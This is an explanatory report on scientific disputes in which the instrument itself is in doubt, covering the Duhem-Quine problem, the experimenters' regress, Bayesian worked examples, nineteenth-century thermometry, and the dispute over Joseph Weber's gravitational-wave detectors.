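# How research communities settle disputes when the shared measuring instrument is itself contested

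## Why a disputed instrument can cause a deadlock

Researchers settle most factual disagreements by agreeing on an instrument and taking a reading, and the side that predicted a different reading gives way. Instruments here include not only physical devices such as thermometers and telescopes but also study designs, statistical procedures and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, on which people compare AI systems), because each turns a question into a reading. This process breaks down when the two sides also disagree about whether the instrument works. Physicists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all run into this problem, and philosophers have argued about it for more than a century.

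Repeated measurements can settle a dispute about a result, but not one about the instrument that produced it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a parcel weighs more than two kilograms, and the scale shows 2.1. If one of them suspects a one-off mistake, weighing the parcel again will settle the argument. But if one of them thinks the scale reads too high, weighing the parcel ten more times won't help, because every new reading is open to the same doubt. They need an independent check, such as a bag of sugar whose weight they both accept.

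People usually don't notice how much trust a reading requires. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described someone who measures a battery's voltage because they want to light a bulb. That person reasonably relies on the theory behind the meter without wanting to test it. A physiologist who uses a thermometer likewise borrows a theory of temperature from physics. But a physicist who doubts that theory has no other field to borrow from.

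### The Duhem-Quine problem

Duhem's argument starts from the claim that "without theory it is impossible to regulate a single instrument". He thought a physicist always works with two pieces of apparatus at once, the glass and metal one on the bench and an idealised one that the physicist reasons about. Getting from one to the other takes theory. A prediction therefore follows only from a hypothesis combined with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instrument behaves. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

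Duhem's example comes from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a particular arrangement of two interfering beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the beams, the bands did not appear, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem pointed out that Wiener had made other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity and that the blackening of a photographic plate tracks that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who measured intensity by potential energy instead could keep Neumann's hypothesis, because this changed what the plate's blackening was taken to show.

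Duhem confined the point to physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951, which is why it carries both names. In practice, it isn't always obvious where the fault lies, as two episodes described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* show. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed there was an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's prediction, they supposed there was a planet called Vulcan, but this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

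Duhem's answer was that scientists eventually decide by "good sense". Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), finds this unsatisfying. It is easy to agree with her, because unless someone can spell out what good sense recommends, we can't rule out that prestige or self-interest determines the outcome.

### The experimenters' regress

Researchers can try to settle the dispute by testing the instrument separately, but this is hardest when they are looking for something nobody has yet detected. A good detector is one that gives the right result. The right result depends on whether the thing is there, and finding that out requires a good detector. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Similarly, someone sweeping a field with a home-made metal detector and no spade cannot tell whether silence means the field is empty or the detector is broken.

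Collins drew a strong conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* reports it, he held that no formal criteria decide whether an apparatus is working, and that scientists break the circle by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part. (His evidence came largely from Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors, and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disputes his reading of it.)

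The regress takes hold where the two sides have not agreed in advance on a sign of success, however easy or difficult the experiment is. Collins did not think it threatened every experiment. He had also studied a physicist who, despite experience and good contacts, had great trouble building a type of gas laser. Nobody was ever in doubt about whether the laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Collins called this a "universally agreed criterion of experimental quality", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes.

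Historians have claimed to find this circularity in experiments as early as the seventeenth century. Robert Boyle's air-pump leaked, and Thomas Hobbes used the leaks to attack Boyle's experiments. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer argued that anyone who built a second pump could judge it only by whether it reproduced Boyle's effects, which meant accepting the effects before checking them. Thermometry has a similar circularity, which philosophers call the problem of nomic measurement.

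Boyd thinks the circle is usually avoidable. Experimenters calibrate an instrument by checking it against inputs whose values they already know, and a useful calibration uses a signal other than the one they are looking for. It therefore relies on earlier procedures rather than on the disputed result. Those procedures also rest on assumptions, and the chain eventually ends at assumptions that people have adopted provisionally. She claims that later results can give people reason to correct these assumptions. That seems right as an account of how the circle can be broken, but it does not guarantee that two hostile camps will adopt the same provisional assumptions.

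### What it means for an instrument to be good

People who call an instrument "good" may mean any of several things, and quite a few disputes last longer than necessary because the parties mean different things by the word.

Reliability is how closely an instrument's readings match when someone measures the same thing again. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable, even if it is off by four kilograms.

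Construct validity is how far an instrument measures the thing its users say it measures. A written exam on the rules of the road may measure reading skill as much as driving. Repeating the exam would not reveal this, because a slow reader who can drive will do badly every time, and the exam will look reliable.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the instrument under test. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, they can find the ground truth by tipping the sweets out and counting them.

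A positive control tests an instrument on a case where the signal is definitely present, so a working instrument should detect it. For example, a smoke alarm should sound when someone holds a smouldering match under it. A negative control tests the instrument on a case where the signal is definitely absent, so a working instrument should detect nothing. The same alarm should stay quiet in clean air. Experimenters like to run both because an alarm that never sounds would pass the negative control, and one that never stops would pass the positive control.

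Researchers can check an instrument by using it on cases where the correct result is already known. Hydrogen emits light at well-established wavelengths, the Balmer series, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recommends checking whether a new type of spectrometer reproduces them. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, suggest testing a technique for dating archaeological finds on objects that already have their dates chiselled into them. In disputes that deadlock, experimenters usually lack such known cases for the quantity at issue and have to use a stand-in.

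### One reading, two conclusions

A small calculation shows how a deadlock can arise even when nobody is stubborn. Let H mean that the effect is real, and R that the instrument is sound. Assume that H and R are independent at first, so learning about one would not change anyone's opinion of the other. The instrument gives either a positive reading or a null reading, which indicates no effect. If R is true, a null reading has probability 0.1 when H is true and 0.9 when H is false. If R is false, a null reading has probability 0.5 whether or not H is true.

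Two researchers accept all of those figures, and both are undecided about the instrument, with P(R) = 0.5. They differ only about the effect, for which the believer starts with P(H) = 0.9 and the sceptic with P(H) = 0.1. The instrument then gives one null reading.

The believer starts with 0.45 on "real effect, sound instrument", 0.45 on "real effect, unsound instrument", and 0.05 on each of the two cases with no effect. To apply Bayes' rule, the believer multiplies each figure by the probability of a null reading in that case, which gives 0.045, 0.225, 0.045 and 0.025. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.34, gives the believer's new beliefs, with P(H) at about 0.79 and P(R) at about 0.26. For the sceptic, the same steps give about 0.05 and 0.62.

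After the null reading, the believer and the sceptic both believe less strongly in the effect. They began in perfect agreement about the instrument but now disagree, because each used the reading to judge the instrument as well as the effect. The believer expected a real effect, and so gave a sound instrument only an 18% chance of a null reading, against 50% for an unsound one. The null therefore made the believer trust the instrument less. The sceptic gave a sound instrument an 82% chance of a null, so the same reading made the sceptic trust it more.

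Neither has reasoned badly. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people who follow the rules of probability can move in opposite directions on the same evidence. This can happen only if they disagree about some other factor that affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis in question. In their example, two onlookers watch an unfinished chess game in which white is ahead. They agree about the position but disagree about who has the white pieces, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. In the example above, R is the hypothesis and H is the other factor.

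Real scientists have shifted blame in this way, and on a larger scale. Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) reconstructs the beliefs of nineteenth-century astronomers who learned that the Moon's motion was speeding up in a way Newton's theory did not explain. The prediction also depended on the assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was appreciably changing the Earth's rotation rate. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so this was in effect an assumption about an instrument. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. The anomaly lowers these to about 0.897 and 0.003. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the assumption still falls to 0.067. The theory loses so little because, by Dorling's estimate, only about 2% of the belief in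 rival theories belonged to rivals that could have explained the anomaly any better.

Not everyone accepts this as a solution to Duhem's problem. Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), objected that the standard calculation begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and offered a different one. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, sets out the resulting formula. Take a central hypothesis h and an auxiliary assumption a, and suppose an observation counts against h only by showing that h and a cannot both be true. Then

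new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h)).

If the auxiliary has a probability of 0.5, someone who starts at 0.9 on the hypothesis drops only to 0.82, while someone who starts at 0.5 drops to 0.33. Gershman stresses that this robustness follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require wishful thinking. However, it doesn't show that the strong starting belief was sensible.

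The calculation does not justify every kind of stubbornness. Before the reading, the believer could work out that a null would lower P(R) to 0.26 and a positive reading would raise it to 0.62. Weighted by their probabilities, those values average to exactly 0.5, which was the believer's starting point. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, notes that standard Bayesian assumptions always require a person's present opinion to match their estimate of their future rational opinion, though Dorst goes on to reject those assumptions. Under the standard assumptions, a researcher who knows in advance that every possible result will lower their trust in the instrument should already have lowered it.

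### What a positive control can do

Suppose someone then tests the instrument on a positive control that a sound instrument passes 95% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, and the instrument passes. The table shows both researchers' beliefs at each stage.

| | Believer, at start | After null | After control | Sceptic, at start | After null | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
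| H and R | 0.450 | 0.132 | 0.436 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| H, not R | 0.450 | 0.662 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| R, not H | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.614 | 0.957 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.450 | 0.341 | 0.028 |
| **P(H)** | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **P(R)** | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The believer moves to P(H) of about 0.55 and P(R) of about 0.87, even though nobody has taken a new reading of the effect. The believer's main explanation for the old null result was a broken instrument. The control made that explanation less likely, so the old result now counts much more heavily against H.

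Even complete certainty that the instrument was sound would leave the believer at 0.5, because a single null reading from a sound instrument exactly cancels starting odds of nine to one. But passing the control makes the next reading more informative. A second null now takes the believer down to about 0.20, compared with about 0.69 without the control, assuming that an unsound instrument gives independent random readings with either result equally likely. If the instrument had failed the control, both researchers would have returned almost to where they started, at about 0.89 and 0.09.

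All this depends on both sides accepting the control as a fair stand-in for the real signal. Pressing a smoke alarm's test button sounds the horn, but someone who suspects that dust has blocked the sensor can reasonably remain unconvinced. In the calculation, a believer who thinks an unsound instrument would pass the control as easily as a sound one stays at 0.79 and 0.26, however many times the instrument passes. Collins raised this objection to calibration as a solution to the regress. In a passage that Feiten reproduces in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, he wrote that calibration assumes a "near identity of effect" between the substitute signal and the unknown one. This assumption is usually too trivial for anyone to notice, but in a controversy someone does.

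The starting assumption that the hypothesis and the soundness of the instrument are independent can also fail. Bovens and Hartmann, whose model likewise treats the two as separate unknowns, call independence plausible only when the reasons for trusting the instrument are unrelated to the hypothesis. Often one broad theory supports both the hypothesis and trust in the instrument. Bovens and Hartmann found that a positive reading can then leave a scientist less confident in the hypothesis than it would have without the theory, even though the theory increases trust in the instrument.

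The ten disputes that follow range from thermometers in the 1770s to the 2026 benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for analyzing the inside of a neural network. This report includes them because participants or later historians left a good record of what each side argued and what happened next. They are not a random sample, so they can show how a deadlock may end but not how often each outcome occurs.

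## Thermometers that disagreed, 1770s to 1850s

Suppose someone fills three glass thermometers, one with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, and marks each 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, with a hundred equal degrees between. The three agree at those two points but not between them. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26.

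The equal divisions are accurate only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree of temperature. At most one of these three liquids can do that. From the 1770s to the 1840s, investigators argued about which fluid to trust, and the main candidates were mercury, alcohol and air.

### The problem of nomic measurement

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang called the obstacle they faced the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, sets it out in four steps:

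1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a mercury column.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. They cannot discover or test that law by experiment, because they would need to know the values of X as well as Y.

Plotting mercury's volume against the real temperature would show whether it expands evenly, but as Chang pointed out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, the real temperature would have to come from a thermometer that people already trusted. A theory of how liquids expand would not help, because testing it would also require a trusted thermometer. This problem closely resembles the experimenters' regress, except that nobody doubted that there was something to detect.

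Even the two fixed points were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers, the best of which differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that dissolved air was partly responsible. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Investigators eventually got a more reliable fixed point by holding the thermometer in steam at standard pressure instead of in the water. They could tell that steam was better from its steadier readings, without knowing the true temperature. Steadiness couldn't settle the middle of the scale, because a melting wax might hold a steady temperature without anyone knowing what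 number to assign it.

### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc's solution was to make water whose temperature he could work out by arithmetic. Suppose he mixes a kilogram of water at 0 with a kilogram at 100 in an insulated vessel. The hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, so if every degree takes the same amount of heat, the mixture ends up at 50. In general, mixing a mass m₁ at temperature t₁ with a mass m₂ at t₂ gives

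t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

so three kilograms at 0 and one at 100 should give 25. A good thermometer placed in the mixture should read the calculated figure.

De Luc published his results in 1772, using a scale on which water boils at 80. In a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest of the eight or so liquids he reported, and he concluded that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers. Yet even in his own test, mercury did not match the calculated temperature exactly. For each five-degree drop in that temperature, the mercury reading fell by 5.3 degrees near the boiling point but only 4.6 near the freezing point.

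The weak point of De Luc's test is its assumption that the specific heat of water is constant, meaning that every degree takes the same amount of heat. If water instead needed 10% more heat per degree above 50 than below it, mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 would give a temperature of about 52.3. A perfect thermometer would then fail the test, while one that read 50 would pass despite an error of more than two degrees. Checking whether the specific heat is constant itself requires a thermometer, because someone would have to add equal amounts of heat to water and measure how many degrees it rises each time.

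De Luc's critics included supporters of the caloric theory, which held that heat is a material substance called caloric. John Dalton raised the objection in 1808 and thought that De Luc's calculated temperatures for mixtures were too low. He followed William Irvine, who held that the caloric in a body equals its capacity for caloric multiplied by its absolute temperature. Dalton noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix. He thought that a smaller volume meant a smaller capacity, so the same caloric would give the mixture a higher temperature.

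René-Just Haüy used a different version of the theory, Antoine Lavoisier's, and reached the opposite conclusion. In this version, some caloric combines chemically with matter and stops affecting the thermometer. Haüy argued that a body needs more of this combined caloric at lower temperatures, and that De Luc's mixtures must therefore be colder than calculated.

Nobody could test these corrections, because nobody could measure how much caloric a body held in combined form. Irvine's theory did let people calculate absolute zero from the heat a substance absorbs when its heat capacity changes, but the results disagreed too widely to be useful. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, Irvine got −900°F, Dalton got −4,000°F to −11,000°F, and Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got −600°C to −14,000°C.

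Laplace later used the caloric theory to argue for air. In 1821 he proposed that a gas of density ρ, with an amount c of free caloric in each molecule, has pressure P = K₁ρ²c² and temperature T = K₂ρc², with K₁ and K₂ constant. Dividing one equation by the other shows that P is proportional to ρT. At constant pressure, then, the volume of a gas rises in exact proportion to its temperature, as an accurate thermometer requires. The derivation is valid, but c was another quantity that nobody could observe. One experimental result did favour gases. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had both found that all gases expand by the same fraction when heated equally. This doesn't show that gases expand evenly, because they could all be uneven in the same way.

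### Regnault's test of comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, who was measuring the properties of steam for the French government, stopped trying to prove that any fluid was correct. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Chang calls this criterion comparability. Regnault could use it to reject a type of thermometer without relying on any theory of heat.

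Regnault published his results in 1847. He took mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, all of which read 100 at the boiling point, and compared them with an air thermometer. The table shows how many degrees each one read above (+) or below (−) the air thermometer, based on the figures that NYU reproduces from Chang's book:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Ordinary glass | Swedish glass | Green glass | Crystal |
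|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| 200 | −0.30 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +1.25 |
| 250 | +0.05 | +1.44 | +1.85 | +3.00 |
| 300 | +1.08 | no figure | no figure | +5.72 |
| 350 | +4.00 | no figure | no figure | +10.50 |

In the hottest comparison, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. The glass expands as well as the mercury, and different glasses expand differently.

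Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. One thermometer held air at a pressure of about 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and the other at about 583. He heated them together in stages to about 340°C, and the largest difference he found between their readings was 0.29 degrees. Air expands far more than mercury does, so the behaviour of the glass affects an air thermometer much less. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

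A thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide) did less well, reading almost three degrees below an air thermometer at about 320°C. The result of the test therefore depends on what counts as one type, since air thermometers passed but gas thermometers as a group would have failed. A defender of mercury could likewise have narrowed the type to thermometers made with glass of a single recipe. Air still had the better claim, because its readings stayed consistent despite a large change in density, while mercury's changed with the container.

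The test settled the argument because it required so few assumptions. De Luc had to assume that heat is conserved and that water's specific heat is constant, and a critic could blame either assumption for an unwelcome result, as Duhem later pointed out about experiments in general. Regnault needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experiment can prove this principle, but a supporter of mercury could hardly deny it and still claim to be measuring something.

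Although Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, he used them inside his own apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. The tubes held little air, so an error there had little effect, and mercury thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures. He also judged the final readings by whether they agreed, regardless of how he had obtained them.

Comparability can't show that an instrument is right. Suppose a type of thermometer always reads t²/100 when the true temperature is t. It is correct at 0 and at 100, and it is reliable because every copy agrees with every other, but it isn't valid, because at a true temperature of 50 every copy reads 25. The test could also have failed to produce a winner. Mercury and air might both have passed while disagreeing with each other, or every fluid might have failed, and Regnault would then have needed another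 way to choose.

### Kelvin's absolute temperature

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but saw this limitation. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". The scale was good enough for practical purposes but still defined by the behaviour of one substance.

Thomson wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance, so he used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies it runs between, whatever substance the engine uses. Thomson proposed to define the degrees so that one unit of heat passing down through any degree would always produce the same work. On this scale, 50 on the air thermometer became about 53.3, and 200 became about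 180.4.

Carnot's theory treated heat like water passing through a waterwheel, with as much coming out as went in. James Joule convinced Thomson that an engine actually turns some of the heat into work, so Thomson reworked the theory. Joule and Thomson (1854), in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, then gave a new definition. If a perfectly reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at T₂, then

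T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Joule and Thomson kept a hundred degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, which put melting ice at about 273.7 on their absolute scale. An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would therefore take in about 1.37 units of heat for every unit of heat it gave out.

Nobody can build such an engine, because it would have no friction and lose no heat, so Joule and Thomson used an ideal gas to link their definition to a real thermometer. Let t be the temperature on an ideal gas thermometer, counted from the point where the gas's pressure would fall to zero, and let W be the work the gas does as it expands at a constant temperature. The gas law gives dW/dt = W/t. The new definition gives dW/dT = JQ/T, where Q is the heat absorbed and J converts heat into units of work. The two equations match if JQ = W, meaning all the heat the gas absorbs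 turns into work. An ideal gas thermometer would then show absolute temperature exactly.

Real gases deviate slightly from ideal behavior, and Joule and Thomson measured by how much. They forced air through a porous plug, which lowered its pressure. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but air at 17°C cooled by about 0.26 degrees for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. They combined this figure with Regnault's data on air to calculate how far his standard thermometer departed from the absolute scale. The difference was less than a twentieth of a degree between 0 and 100°C, and about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

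The plug experiment supplied evidence that more measurements like Regnault's could not have supplied. Joule and Thomson noted that one could learn nothing about absolute temperature from even a complete record of air's pressure in every state, because determining it requires some observation of heat. A later nineteenth-century paper, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, treated the question as settled. It credited Regnault with good reasons for preferring air, and Joule and Thomson with establishing that his thermometers agreed in practice with the thermodynamic scale.

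Part of that agreement came from the choice of definition, which the air thermometer had helped to shape. The air thermometer was more than three degrees out at 50 by the 1848 definition, but almost perfect by the 1854 one. Joule and Thomson said they could adopt the new definition "with great advantage" because the relevant function of temperature already followed the air scale so closely. They also wanted to keep a connection with existing thermometers.

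### Epistemic iteration

There was also a circularity in the measurements, because Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers to measure the cooling that they used to correct ordinary thermometers. NYU describes how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ is a small correction that they estimated from the plug experiments:

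φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³.

Here p₀ is the standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula requires the absolute temperature T, which they were trying to find, so they put in the air thermometer's reading instead. They used the result to correct the thermometer and could then repeat the calculation with the corrected reading.

The corrections should settle down. At 300°C and standard pressure, φ is only about 0.00013, and an error of 0.4 degrees in the air reading changes it by about 0.2%, so a second round of correction makes almost no difference. Chang adds that a small first correction is not enough in principle, and that someone should check that the corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases converge on the same values.

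Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. People start with an unproven standard, use it to investigate, and then correct it using what they learn. Thermometry had worked this way from the beginning. People first trusted simple tubes of liquid because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives a single reading, so people came to trust it over their hands.

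Iteration can also fail. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood introduced a furnace thermometer based on how much pieces of clay shrink in the heat. He used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect it to the Fahrenheit scale, and calculated that one of his degrees equaled 130 of Fahrenheit's. That put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F, when the modern figure is about 1,763°F. Most of the rival methods, based on things like expanding metals, melting ice and heated air, gave figures between about 1,700°F and 1,900°F, though a couple gave figures as low as 1,000°F. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reports Chang's view that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. The critics were still right to reject the clay scale.

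### A real quantity, or only agreement?

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of success shows. Chang, a coherentist about measurement, thinks people can trust a thermometer when it fits with other instruments, theories and practices, because nobody can compare its readings with temperature itself. Convergence gives people something stable to build on, but he denies that it amounts to getting closer to the truth. He even holds that absolute temperature had no "real" values until people found a successful way to measure it. Bas van Fraassen has a similar view, and says of the time before the first thermometer that "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

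Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that measurement develops in loops like these but rejects the conclusion. One of his two main arguments is that methods with different theoretical assumptions often arrive at the same number. In the early twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a mole of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan got a similar figure from the electric charge on oil drops. Claude Pouillet had found comparable agreement for temperature in 1837. His thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals, put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that.

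Isaac's other argument is about precision. People can redraw the boundaries of a category to make an awkward case fit, but the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone takes a reading. If repeated measurements keep getting closer together, the world must be stable at the point people are measuring. He concludes that successful measurements reveal real fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and the pattern of distances between them, even if our theories about them later change.

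This argument is convincing about the fixed points. Agreement among Regnault's colleagues could not have made his two air thermometers match to within 0.3 degrees. The argument is less convincing about the spacing of degrees. The interval from 100 to 200 on the air thermometer covers about 80 degrees on Thomson's 1848 scale and about 100 on his 1854 scale. Neither definition depends on a particular substance, and careful experimenters could measure precisely on either scale, so convergence and precision do not show which spacing is real. A realist can reply that both scales describe the same underlying fact, the ratio of heats that any ideal engine would exchange between two bodies, and that people chose only how to convert that ratio into degrees.

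## Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors, 1969 to 1975

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts these ripples in space, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Everyone in the dispute over mercury and air thermometers had agreed that bodies have temperatures, but Weber had no similar agreement to build on. Nobody had detected a gravitational wave before, so nobody knew what a working detector ought to show. By 1975 almost everyone in the field had decided that Weber was wrong. Harry Collins and Allan Franklin have since disagreed about whether evidence or persuasion ended the dispute.

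### How the bars worked

Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder weighing about one and a half tons, hung in a vacuum tank. A passing wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles per second, should make the cylinder ring, and crystals glued to it turned the vibration into a voltage. The metal had to ring well, and a good aluminium bar rings for at least 100,000 cycles, or about a minute. Trimble (2017), in *Wired by Weber*, recalls a colleague's remark that lumps of tungsten "went glump when you hit them". Virginia Trimble, an astronomer, married Weber in 1972 and worked on some of the data.

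Heat keeps a bar at room temperature vibrating with an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This vibration rarely changes much in a tenth of a second, so Weber looked for sudden changes. Since a lorry or an earth tremor could also cause one, he ran a second bar about 1,000 kilometres away, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A gravitational wave would cross that distance in a few thousandths of a second and jolt both bars almost together, while a lorry would shake only one.

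Weber needed to know how often unrelated jolts to two bars would coincide by chance. *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments* (Weber, Lee and colleagues, 1973) describes the method. A computer listed every tenth of a second in which a bar's signal crossed a threshold. The team set the threshold so that each bar's signal crossed it about 4,000 times a day. A day has 864,000 tenths of a second, so unrelated crossings should coincide about 4,000 × 4,000 / 864,000 = 18.5 times a day, or roughly 385 times in the 20.8 days of the run.

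Weber's group measured the rate of chance coincidences instead of relying on that calculation. They shifted one bar's record by a tenth of a second, then by other delays of up to 90 seconds, and counted the coincidences each time. No wave could jolt the two bars a minute apart, so the shifted counts show what chance alone produces. A plot of these counts against the delay is called a time-delay histogram. The shifted counts averaged 392, close to the calculated figure. The count with no delay was 531, an excess of 139, which was more than five standard deviations.

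This was an ingenious negative control because it used the experiment's own noise. But it could only show that something connected the two records, which could have been either a gravitational wave or a fault in the computer program.

### Too much energy

*Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational* (Physics Today, 1969) reported Weber's first claim of 17 significant coincidences in three months. Weber later told the American Physical Society that he had recorded 200 bursts in six months, which won over many doubters, according to Time's *Far Out Waves*. In 1970 he said the waves seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. Jonathan Logan, reviewing the field for Physics Today in 1973, found a serious error in Weber's original statistics but noted that a correct analysis still left an excess of coincidences.

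Theorists were troubled by the strength of the waves. A bar absorbs only a minute part of the energy passing through it, so a jolt that stands out from the heat implies an enormous wave. In Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Franklin writes that Weber's rate of detection was about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity suggested. Two stars of reduced mass μ (the product of their masses divided by the sum), a distance a apart and circling at angular frequency ω, radiate a power of

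L = (32/5) × (G/c⁵) × μ²a⁴ω⁶.

The factor G/c⁵, the gravitational constant divided by the fifth power of the speed of light, is extremely small. Trimble remembers Weber answering this in his lectures by supposing that the two bodies are so compact that they almost touch at the size of black holes. Then a is about GM/c² and ω about c³/GM, where M is their mass, and the formula gives a power of around c⁵/G, which is extremely large. This showed that violent sources were possible, but not that the galaxy contained enough of them to produce a burst every day.

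Weber also suggested that the bars might be more sensitive than anyone thought, because the metal might hold stored energy that a weak wave could release. This defended his results by revising an assumption about the instrument, a strategy Duhem had described. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested the suggestion by giving their own bar pulses too small to detect, and in two months none became detectable. They then sent in trains of five larger, equal pulses. If the bar had stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it up and produced a bigger response than the last, but all five responses looked the same.

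### The other groups find nothing

Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (October 1973) reported two null results. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories had searched at 710 cycles per second for three months, and Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had collected 18 days of data at 1,695 cycles per second. Drever's group also found too few short pulses to account for Weber's reports, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016).

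Garwin and Levine's bar weighed only 118 kilograms. They expressed its energy as a temperature, so that an average room-temperature vibration is about 300 kelvin. *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz* (1973) reports at most one jolt above 537 kelvin in nine days. They detected 60% of the artificial 600-kelvin jolts they gave the bar. In Weber's early results, simultaneous coincidences outnumbered delayed ones by ten to one. In a companion paper, *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence detections* (1973), Garwin and Levine calculated that waves able to produce that ratio would have shown up even in their single bar, but they left open the possibility that the waves had been real in 1969 and 1970 and had since become rarer or weaker.

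Weber replied that the IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, and that it and its successor were the least sensitive of nine installations. His objection to the first bar had some merit, because a lighter bar absorbs less energy from the same wave. Garwin and Levine then ran a 480-kilogram bar for a month and again found nothing. Weber also said that Garwin had overlooked temperature, which changes the frequency at which a bar rings. Garwin answered in Physics Today that his program measured and corrected this drift every few minutes, and that the remaining drift added only 0.04 kelvin to a noise level of 18.5 kelvin.

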